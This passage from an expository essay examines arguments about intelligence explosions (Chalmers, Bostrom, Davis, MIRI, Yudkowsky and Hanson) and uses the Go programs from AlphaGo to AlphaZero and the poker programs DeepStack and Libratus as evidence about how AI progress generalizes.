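Legg and Hutter gave essentially this answer to critics who thought the theorems made universal intelligence impossible. The theorems assume equal weights, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not use. They allowed that someone might prove a similar limit for computable agents under the formula's weights, but knew of no such result. Their answer is correct, but accepting it means giving up on a measure that assumes nothing about the world. Every agent ties under equal weights, so any ranking depends on which problems one expects to meet.

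### Chalmers's argument step by step

Proponents of an intelligence explosion made their case without a satisfactory definition of intelligence. Chalmers's main argument has three premises, one for each of his levels: human-level AI will come before long, AI+ (more intelligent than any person) soon after it, and AI++ (far more intelligent than any person) soon after that. Hutter remarked that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" the problem of defining intelligence, and largely accepted his conclusions.

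Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, if nothing stops the process. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so designers who can look ahead should be able to do it faster. In a 2012 reply to critics, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because the evolution of intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck, and people would observe that it had happened here however unlikely it was.

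The second premise depends on his point that most methods, such as machine learning, leave room for improvement. Brain simulation may be an exception, because a more faithful copy of a brain is not more intelligent than the original.

For the third premise he considers a series of machines, each built by the one before and more intelligent than its builder by at least a fixed amount, δ. However small δ is, enough steps will add up to any gain in intelligence, so the argument depends on whether another step of at least that size is always possible. If a gain of 10 per cent in intelligence allows a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

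The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the argument fails because ever smaller increases reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined the series so that each step is at least δ. This makes the argument valid but leaves open whether real machines would form such a series. His evidence is that small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they can design. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. But comparing what two people produced doesn't show that each designer can produce a better *designer*, which is what the premise claims. Thorstad thinks growth assumptions of this kind don't have enough support.

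The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried instead that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter a great deal. His reply seems right, as long as nobody uses the measure to judge abilities it leaves out.

### Whether correlated abilities bring the scale back

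Chalmers gave a version of the argument without the word "intelligence", in which an ability G amplifies itself and another ability H rises with it. His formal statement specifies exactly how much correlation between G and H the argument needs.

Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. G amplifies itself if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if G′ grows at least in proportion to G after that. Suppose programming ability meets these conditions, and people build a system with 10 per cent more of it than they have. That system can build another with at least 10 per cent more again, and so on. After n generations the level is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human one, which is more than a hundred times by the 49th generation.

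The link between G and H is looser. For any level of H, there must be some level of G beyond which every system in the series exceeds that level of H. H may stall or even fall for a while, as long as it eventually passes each level for good.

Such a link does not bring back the single-scale assumption. One machine in the series can have more G and another more H, and the premise does not determine which is smarter. If several abilities are linked to G in this way, the series ends in machines that beat people at each of them, which is dominance over those abilities.

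But the premise also doesn't determine when this happens. If G and H are both 1 for people, H could equal 1 plus the natural logarithm of G, which satisfies the definition because the logarithm has no upper limit. After 49 generations, G would be more than a hundred times the human level, while H would be less than six times the human level. H would need 1,039 generations to reach a hundred times the human level. If H is the ability to negotiate, for example, the machines could be superb programmers for a very long time before they became equally good negotiators.

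Chalmers puts superintelligence decades after the first machine to surpass people, rather than just at some eventual point, and this requires H to follow G fairly closely. If every important ability rose whenever G did, the machines in the series would fall into the same order whichever ability was measured, and a single scale would rank them all, though only within that family of machines. Chalmers notes that the correlations need not hold for all possible minds, only for some type of system that people can build. This claim is far more modest than the claim that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. Evidence about successive machines could settle it, but Chalmers had none in 2010.

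G also needs meaningful units of its own. Programming combines several skills, such as finding candidate programs and testing them, and these skills may not improve together.

### Bostrom's growth equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the growth of intelligence into an equation. The rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, according to *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The effort depends on people until the machine does most of the work of improving itself, after which it depends on how intelligent the machine is.

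Write I for intelligence, and suppose that optimization power is proportional to I. What happens next depends on recalcitrance. If it stays constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI, where k is a constant. The solution is exponential growth, I = I₀e^(kt), with I₀ as the starting level. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI². The solution is then

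I = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t)

which becomes infinite at the time t = 1/(kI₀). Recalcitrance might also rise in proportion to I, if the easy improvements come first. Then dI/dt = k, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. The table starts all three cases at 1, with k = 0.5 and time in years.

| Years | Recalcitrance rises with I | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
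| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 200 |

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example of ever faster computers, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence in all three columns, so a feedback loop alone does not produce an explosion. The outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes, which the equation does not specify.

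Whether intelligence explodes also depends on the units of I. Hutter shows this with chess. Chess can be played perfectly, so skill at it has an upper limit, which we can call 1. If a program's skill rises steadily from 0 to 1 over one unit of time, its skill at time t is t, and there is no explosion. But we could also measure skill by 1/(1 − I), which still gives better players higher scores. The same program then scores 1/(1 − t) at time t, which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. This is the solution to Bostrom's equation when recalcitrance falls as 1/I and k and I₀ both equal 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program that moves from 0.5 to 0.501 has become only slightly better.

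Universal intelligence has an upper limit too, since no agent can outscore AIXI. Hutter says that, at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but he adds that in a society of machines close to the limit, a tiny lead might decide who survives or holds power, just as a split second decides a race. Nobody knows how far below the limit people are, either. If they are far below it, they would experience a climb towards it as an explosion. Hutter doubts that people are already near the limit, but he cannot quite rule it out.

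### From mouse to Einstein

Even with agreed units, a forecaster needs to know how far apart different levels of intelligence are. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, discusses a picture that Bostrom took from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most people imagine a wide gap between the village idiot and Einstein, but Yudkowsky's scale starts with a mouse and places the two almost side by side. A machine that improved steadily along this scale would take a long time to reach the village idiot, then pass Einstein before people had adjusted to its progress.

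The picture is a useful corrective, because people mostly compare themselves with other people and easily forget how much they all share that a mouse lacks. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls the point "true and important", but he denies that it shows how long the last stretch will take. Researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the mental processes that everybody shares, because people like him are so rare. In the terms of Bostrom's equation, even a short distance can take a long time to cross if recalcitrance is high.

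Games provide some evidence, because their rating systems let researchers measure how long machines took to progress from beginner to champion level. The research group AI Impacts later collected such measurements and found that this took decades in chess, draughts and Go. Moravec's chess graph also shows machines spending about forty years within the human range, which gave plenty of warning before they surpassed the best players.

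This counts against a general rule that machines rush through the human range, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's picture, which is about whole minds. Mice can't play chess, so the game has no counterpart to the long stretch between mouse and man. The weakest and strongest human players also differ greatly in training, not only in natural ability. Nobody was using chess programs to write better ones, whereas Bostrom's fast scenario depends on machines that do the research themselves. The game record does show that the width of the human range varies with the task and has to be measured for each one.

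### Davis's objection and MIRI's reply

Davis first objected to the single scale itself. He wrote that Bostrom assumes intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". Davis expected Bostrom to defend this assumption as a simplification, but argued that without it, important parts of Bostrom's argument become much weaker, particularly the expectation that machines will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

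Davis granted that some related quantities, such as processing speed, memory and brain size, have one dimension, but said nobody knows how they translate into intelligence. Elephants have far larger brains than mice and have not taken over the world. A faster machine only saves time, because one that runs at a tenth of the speed can do the same things in ten times as long. He also questioned whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before human beings appeared, without any spectacular gain in power.

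The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom did not hold the view Davis attributed to him. Bostrom had called one-dimensionality a simplifying assumption, presented his equations as "intended for illustration only", and suggested that one could instead represent a mind as a profile of many abilities. He had also written that a future AI with an IQ of 6,455 might be good at test questions and not much else.

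MIRI also quotes Bostrom on a growth curve that becomes infinite after 18 months. He warns that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner. But with constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows only exponentially when optimization power is proportional to it. To reach infinity in a finite time, optimization power would have to grow faster than intelligence, for instance with its square. Even if the equations are only illustrative, their results are very sensitive to the assumptions.

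MIRI then argues that the single dimension is not essential, and finds Chalmers's version with programming ability more plausible than Bostrom's. It expects general-purpose AI to specialize in some domains and neglect others, and sees no obvious reason to expect anything as informative as *g* among such systems. It would rather ask whether self-improving systems will produce the first superintelligence, how much of their progress will come from an ability that improves itself, and whether that progress will accelerate or keep stalling. It also asks whether other abilities will keep up, and whether the process will take decades, months or hours.

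MIRI has the stronger argument about speed. Davis is right that a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can, given time, but its competitors will not wait for it to finish. An artificial scientist that thought a million times as fast as a person would do about 115 years of human thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years' worth in a day. This comparison does not require a scale of intelligence, because the scientist and the person have the same abilities and differ only in speed.

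Neither side clearly wins the dispute about dimensions. A feedback loop can exist among many abilities, as MIRI says, so Davis has not shown that an explosion is impossible. But the speed of an explosion depends on whether other abilities keep up, a question that cannot arise if intelligence is one number. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* suggests treating both intelligence and recalcitrance as lists of numbers, one for each ability. Its author would still expect rapid growth unless there is a bottleneck.

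A bottleneck greatly slows growth. Suppose that AI research needs both programming and experiments, and moves at the pace of whichever is scarcer. Both start at 1. If programming ability depended only on itself and grew exponentially with k = 0.5, it would reach 148 after ten years. But if experimental capacity rises by only 0.1 a year, because somebody has to build the equipment, programming ability grows at a yearly rate of half that capacity and reaches only 8.5 after ten years. If better programs also speed up the building of equipment, programming ability regains some of the lost growth.

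MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a discovery requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may limit progress more than the machine's thinking speed does, and that people would find it easier to monitor the machine.

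## 2015 to 2018: the victories in Go and what they were taken to show

In 2014, when Davis was disputing Bostrom's picture of growing intelligence, the best Go programs played only as well as strong amateurs. By the end of 2017, a program that had never learned from a human game was far stronger than any person. People who had argued about intelligence explosions in the abstract could now argue about a real case of very fast progress.

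### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The board allows about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, as Demis Hassabis noted in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the company that built the programs described in this section.

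A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a task hard. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of hundred-digit numbers, and a computer can multiply any pair instantly because one short procedure works for all of them. Go was harder because nobody had a short procedure for choosing good moves in every position.

Chess programs look ahead through the possible moves and replies, then score the positions they reach. Looking ahead is much harder in Go, where a midgame position has about 200 possible moves on average, according to Scientific American. Looking fourteen half-moves ahead, as Deep Blue did in chess, would mean examining about 1.6 × 10³² sequences of moves, which would take more than twenty million billion years at Deep Blue's speed. A program can skip many sequences, because one strong reply is enough to rule out a bad move, but even with the best possible skipping, the search would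 still take about four years per move.

Judging who is winning is also harder in Go than in chess, where a rough count of the remaining pieces gives a fair idea. Go stones are all alike, and whether a group is secure or already lost can depend on stones elsewhere and on fights that will end dozens of moves later.

Programmers made progress by giving up on scoring positions directly. In the simplest form of Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many times, and counts the wins. In an example from IEEE Spectrum (2014), random games that start with move A lead to a win 73 per cent of the time and those that start with move B 54 per cent, so the program prefers A. The method requires only the rules of the game, but its estimates are unreliable because the moves are random. If a threat has one good answer among 200 legal moves,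 a random opponent will miss it 199 times out of 200, so the threat looks almost certain to win even though any competent player would answer it.

Most people who followed computer Go therefore expected a long wait. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine would beat a top professional on equal terms in about ten years, though he added that he did not like making predictions. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, reported that experts still expected it to take at least another decade. Kierulf (2016), who writes Go software, admitted in *Google’s AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player* that he had expected to wait at least five years. He had correctly thought that tree search would be essential, but he had underestimated how well general techniques would work and expected a winning program to need more techniques specific to Go.

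### AlphaGo

AlphaGo used two neural networks to guide a tree search. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little to improve the network's outputs.

1. The *policy network* takes a position and gives every possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves by human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57 per cent of the time. The previous record was 44 per cent. It then improved through reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error, in games against itself. The search can concentrate on the few moves that this network favours.
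2. The *value network* takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on games that the policy network had played against itself. Its estimates allow the search to stop long before the end of the game.
3. The *tree search* explores possible continuations thousands of times, using the first network to choose moves and the second to judge where they lead.

At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

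Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate of the chance of winning after that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose there are two legal moves and c is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.8, 90 tries and an average of 0.55, which gives a total of 0.638. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 10 tries and an average of 0.46, which gives a total of 0.642. The search tries B next, although both networks rate A higher. If B's average stays the same, its total falls to 0.627 and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

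In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. But Fan won two of five informal games played with less thinking time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*.

A stronger version of AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of eighteen international titles, in Seoul in March 2016 and won by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. After that game, Yudkowsky suggested that games against a superhuman player might look evenly matched to human observers and still always end in a win for the machine. Lee then won the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) saying that the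 loss had at least partly invalidated the argument.

Silver and Hassabis thought the most important thing about AlphaGo was that it learned by general-purpose methods, which they hoped to extend to climate modelling and the analysis of disease. In a 2016 forum discussion of AlphaGo, one commenter objected that Yudkowsky's argument for the program's importance "proves too much". The commenter reasoned that people had once regarded searching through many possibilities as the foundation of intelligence, so the victories in checkers and chess would have supported the same conclusion. This is a good warning, but AlphaGo differed importantly from Deep Blue, whose scoring rules were useless outside chess. AlphaGo learned to judge positions through training, which DeepMind could repeat on other problems.

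### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a program that skipped this stage. It began with random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. Its only input was the stones on the board and their recent history, without the features that programmers had designed for earlier versions. A single network replaced the earlier two, giving both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win. The program also no longer played out random games, which earlier versions had used alongside the value network.

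The training works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to those of the search and its forecast closer to the actual result. A better network makes the next search stronger, which provides better examples for the next round of training. Apart from a small penalty that discourages extreme settings, the quantity that training reduces is

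(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's forecast, p is the network's probability for a move, π is the search's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the moves. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the search gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the network forecasts 0.5 and the player wins, the total is 0.25 + 1.05, or 1.30. If the network had matched the search's probabilities and forecast 0.9, the total would have been 0.68.

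This loop resembles the self-amplifying ability G in Chalmers's argument, since skill at Go helps to produce a more skilled player. But the program cannot rewrite the training procedure, and AlphaGo Zero shows that an ability can amplify itself very quickly without raising any other ability H.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After three days, it had played 4.9 million practice games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It then beat the older version by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, using 4 of Google's specialized chips against the older version's 48. A larger version trained for 40 days and then won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had recently beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

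Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

| Program | Did it learn from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | No | 3,055 |
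| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | No | 5,185 |

Based on their ratings, AlphaGo Zero was expected to beat Master, the other of the last two full programs, in about 87 games out of 100, and it won 89. A single scale therefore works very well for these programs, as it does for chess players. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer told Science News that the human world champion was a "novice" by comparison (*The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input*). But a program's rating depends on the opponents it has played, and amateurs later found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

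People and machines also differed in which parts of the game they learned easily. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are sequences of threatened captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training, after it had learned much that people consider more advanced. Moravec had noticed the same kind of reversal between chess and walking. Playing like a strong human turned out to be a different skill from playing well. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

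### A general method without a general player

In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board. The new program, AlphaZero, used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of random exploration, which depended on the typical number of legal moves. It played 100 matches of each game against a leading program for that game.

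| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |
| Full training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Practice games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Moves the network can represent | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by being better at selecting which positions to examine. The short training times understate how much computation was used. DeepMind generated the practice games on 5,000 chips, and a single chip would have needed about five years to do what these did in nine hours.

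The table describes one method but three players, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero was a general method, meaning a procedure that can produce a player for many different games, but it was not a general player, meaning a single system that can play many games itself. Its Go network has an output for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing, so it cannot represent a chess move. *Learning to Play* (2026) makes the same point about transfer, which is the use in one domain of what a system learned in another. It reports that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

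A program that switched between the three networks would beat every human at all three games. But it would be useless at a fourth game until somebody wrote down the rules, designed the inputs and outputs, and ran the training again. A chess player who takes up shogi, by contrast, already knows to protect the king and look for forks.

The distinction matters for claim (c), that victories in some domains are evidence about the rest. Deep Blue's victory gave almost no reason to expect a victory in Go, because its builders would have had to start again. AlphaGo Zero's success was a good reason to expect success in chess and shogi, which followed within two months. The method carried over, and all three games have two players, no hidden information and rules that a computer can simulate exactly.

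### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", their word for one AI system suddenly leaping far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could produce such a leap. Hanson expected progress to depend on a lot of knowledge about particular domains and on components from many specialized companies, so that no small team could get very far ahead.

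In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the new program was evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He took Hanson's view to imply that accumulated human knowledge should protect against rapid gains, yet AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. He also noted that a single laboratory had built it from simple parts. Within two years, programs had gone from never beating a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. Because they had done this without redesigning themselves, he concluded that progress resembling foom did not even require self-improvement.

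He conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he thought Hanson's view implied that progress should be slow and dependent on many suppliers even in machines as general as people. If so, he argued, machines without that generality should not have progressed as AlphaGo had.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world over a range of tasks as broad as the economy, not about speed in one task. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that gave superhuman results at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and nobody took them as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Most useful software combines many of these tools in complicated ways, and he expected broad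 intelligence to be complicated too. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

Both of them indicated what evidence might change their views. After AlphaGo's first victories, Hanson asked for a systematic set of data on software projects. He said he would take foom more seriously if some class of AI programs turned out to have unusually broad uses and to advance in unusually large jumps. In 2017 he added that the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. Hanson would therefore have been wrong if a simple system had become strong across most of the economy and put one team far ahead of the rest of the world.

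Yudkowsky said Hanson could still be right if the world outside games is full of facts that people took centuries to collect, that fast thinking cannot replace, and that machines cannot quickly absorb. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. If it were true, rapid learning in Go would be a poor guide to learning elsewhere, and Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero would be wrong. The result in Go would also have been evidence against his view if the winning program had needed expert knowledge and components from many firms.

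Yudkowsky was right on the narrow question, since human knowledge of a domain turned out to be no barrier where a computer can simulate that domain perfectly. But his "two years" depends on when he starts counting. AI Impacts found that computer Go took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level.

Hanson was right that one game reveals little about the breadth of a system. But he could have given the same reply after any single success, and a reader could fairly ask how many general tools would have to appear before he changed his mind. His expectation that broad systems would be complicated has also held up poorly. Language models apply one fairly simple design to a very wide range of tasks, and Yudkowsky later wrote that systems which generalize had needed even less complexity than he expected. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which did without human knowledge, those models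 learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky also came to think it more plausible that AI could remain for a time at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

### What the programmers built in

The psychologist Gary Marcus questioned whether AlphaGo Zero had really started from nothing. Its makers had described it as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote what a mind can do as a function of four things:

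cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

A learning system can draw on built-in algorithms (a), representations (r) and knowledge (k), and on experience (e). A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a, and would get everything else from experience. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of the first three. Its programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the shape of the board, and network layers that recognize the same pattern wherever it appears. They also supplied the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected.

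Nobody disputed this list. Silver and colleagues had published most of it themselves, as the knowledge that one would have to replace before the program could learn another game. People disagreed about how important it was. Marcus pointed out that an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had much less built in, with no rules and no tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and failed, but he offered no evidence. The ratings partly support his view of search, because AlphaGo Zero is 2,130 points weaker without it. But the network alone is nearly as strong as the complete program that beat Fan Hui, and it learned to play that well from experience.

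AlphaZero provides a partial test, because it did not use the symmetries of the board and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. But it also played more than four times as many practice games, and the extra experience may have made up for the missing knowledge, so the comparison cannot show that the built-in knowledge was worthless. In 2019 DeepMind went further with MuZero, which kept the tree search but learned its own model of each game instead of searching with the rules.

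Marcus's argument about scope is stronger. Success with a small set of built-in parts shows that those parts suffice for similar tasks, and he expected them to work less well on less similar ones. The similar tasks here were two-player games with perfect information, no chance and a strict winner and loser. By contrast, *Diplomacy* requires players to form alliances, charades requires acting, and the poker program DeepStack had needed different built-in structures. Even within Go, AlphaGo Zero might have needed retraining to play on a board of another size or to lose on purpose, both of which any human player can attempt immediately. Marcus found no evidence that it could transfer what it had learned from one game to another.

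He was confident that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it suggested. He acknowledged that he was less sure AI in general needs more built-in knowledge, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds help across many problems.

### From Go to science

DeepMind had always intended to use its methods outside games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis 2017) named protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials as structured problems that similar techniques might solve. In 2020 the company's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and DeepMind later published predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

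In his essay for the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match, Hassabis traced his own company's successes from Go through AlphaFold to mathematics and the design of algorithms. The link to AlphaFold 2 is less direct, because it learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning to prove mathematical statements, and together with a geometry program it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal mathematics suits the method because a computer can check every step of a proof, much as it can check whether a move in Go is legal.

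These results show that the techniques can work outside games, but not that a single system was getting better at everything, because DeepMind built a new system for each problem. Hassabis describes the company's scientific models as "highly specialized" and thinks the largest breakthroughs will need general systems that can find connections between subjects. He also sets a standard for creativity that AlphaGo did not meet, which is to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

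His proposal for reaching general AI combines the broad knowledge of DeepMind's Gemini models with AlphaGo's search and planning, and lets the resulting system call on specialized tools. A general model that needed the shape of a protein could call AlphaFold. This would make it harder to say where one system ends and another begins. Moravec's flood could then consist of many separate programs and still count as one machine, provided that a central component could select the right program and use its output appropriately.

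## 2017 to 2019: the victories in poker and what they added

Poker differs from Go, chess and shogi in that each player holds cards nobody else can see, and a player who never bluffs is easy to beat. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published three programs, DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, that had beaten professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game. The builders could not simply reuse AlphaGo's search, so poker was a more independent test than another board game would have been.

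### Why hidden cards change the problem

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer later lays five shared cards face up in three stages. In each of four rounds of betting, players can bet, match a bet, or fold and lose the chips they have already bet. In the no-limit version, a player may bet all their chips at any time.

The main difficulty in poker is the hidden cards, not the luck of the deal. Backgammon has dice, and programs have beaten people at it for decades. Michael Bowling, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who worked on DeepStack, told Communications of the ACM that "randomness is not nearly as hard a problem" as hidden information.

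A simplified poker game shows why. The pot holds two chips, and Ann privately receives a winning or a losing card with equal probability. She can check, in which case the card determines who takes the pot, or she can bet two more chips. If she bets, Bob can fold and give her the pot, or call by matching her bet.

- If Ann bets only with winning cards, Bob learns to fold whenever she bets. She takes two chips half the time, an average of 1 per hand.
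- If she bets with every card, Bob learns to call every time. She gains four chips with a winning card and loses two with a losing one, which again averages 1.
- If she bets with every winning card and half of her losing cards, Bob cannot do anything about it. In every three calls he loses two chips twice and wins four once, so he does no better by calling than by folding. Ann averages 1.5 chips whatever he does.

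The best play is therefore random, in the right proportions. A bluff also has no fixed value, since it gains Ann two chips if Bob folds and loses her two if he calls, and his choice depends on how often he thinks she bluffs. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus and Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University, state the general principle in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*: "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played".

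AlphaGo's search depends on positions having fixed values, which its value network can estimate. Brown and Sandholm (2019) use rock-paper-scissors to show how this fails when moves are hidden. Suppose a program chooses first, in secret, and assumes its opponent will pick each move a third of the time. Every choice looks equally good, so the program may always play rock. An opponent who notices will play paper and win every time. To value a poker position properly, a program needs to know how likely each player is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and those probabilities depend on how both players bet.

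### Equilibrium and regret

If Ann bluffs with half of her losing cards and Bob calls half of her bets, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often will not lose to anyone on average. But the strategy won't necessarily win by much. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which only ties on average with someone who always plays rock.

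Programs can find an equilibrium by tracking regret, which is how much more another action would have scored. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who chooses rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have scored 1, so its regret is 2. Under regret matching, the player chooses each action in the next round with probability proportional to its total regret, which here means paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The table adds a second round, in which the player draws scissors at random and the opponent plays rock.

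| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 (rock against paper) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mix for round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 (scissors against rock) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mix for round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If two copies of this rule play each other for long enough, each copy's average mix approaches one third for each move, though the mix in any one round may keep shifting.

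Counterfactual regret minimization does the same at every decision point in a larger game. The program plays a hand against itself, then calculates what each alternative to its decisions would have earned. It can do this because it has both players' strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy provably approaches an equilibrium.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017) that they had essentially solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, which has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. With no limit on bets, the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰, too many for any computer to visit. For years programmers instead solved a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical, then used that solution to play the real game. The results were poor. In 2015 a program of this kind, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals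 by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750. Professionals consider a lead of 50 mbb sizable.

### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) works out a new strategy at every decision and discards it after acting, instead of preparing one for the whole game. To stay consistent with its earlier play, it records the probability that it would have bet as it did with each possible hand, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand the opponent might hold. A new strategy must not let the opponent expect to win more than these recorded amounts.

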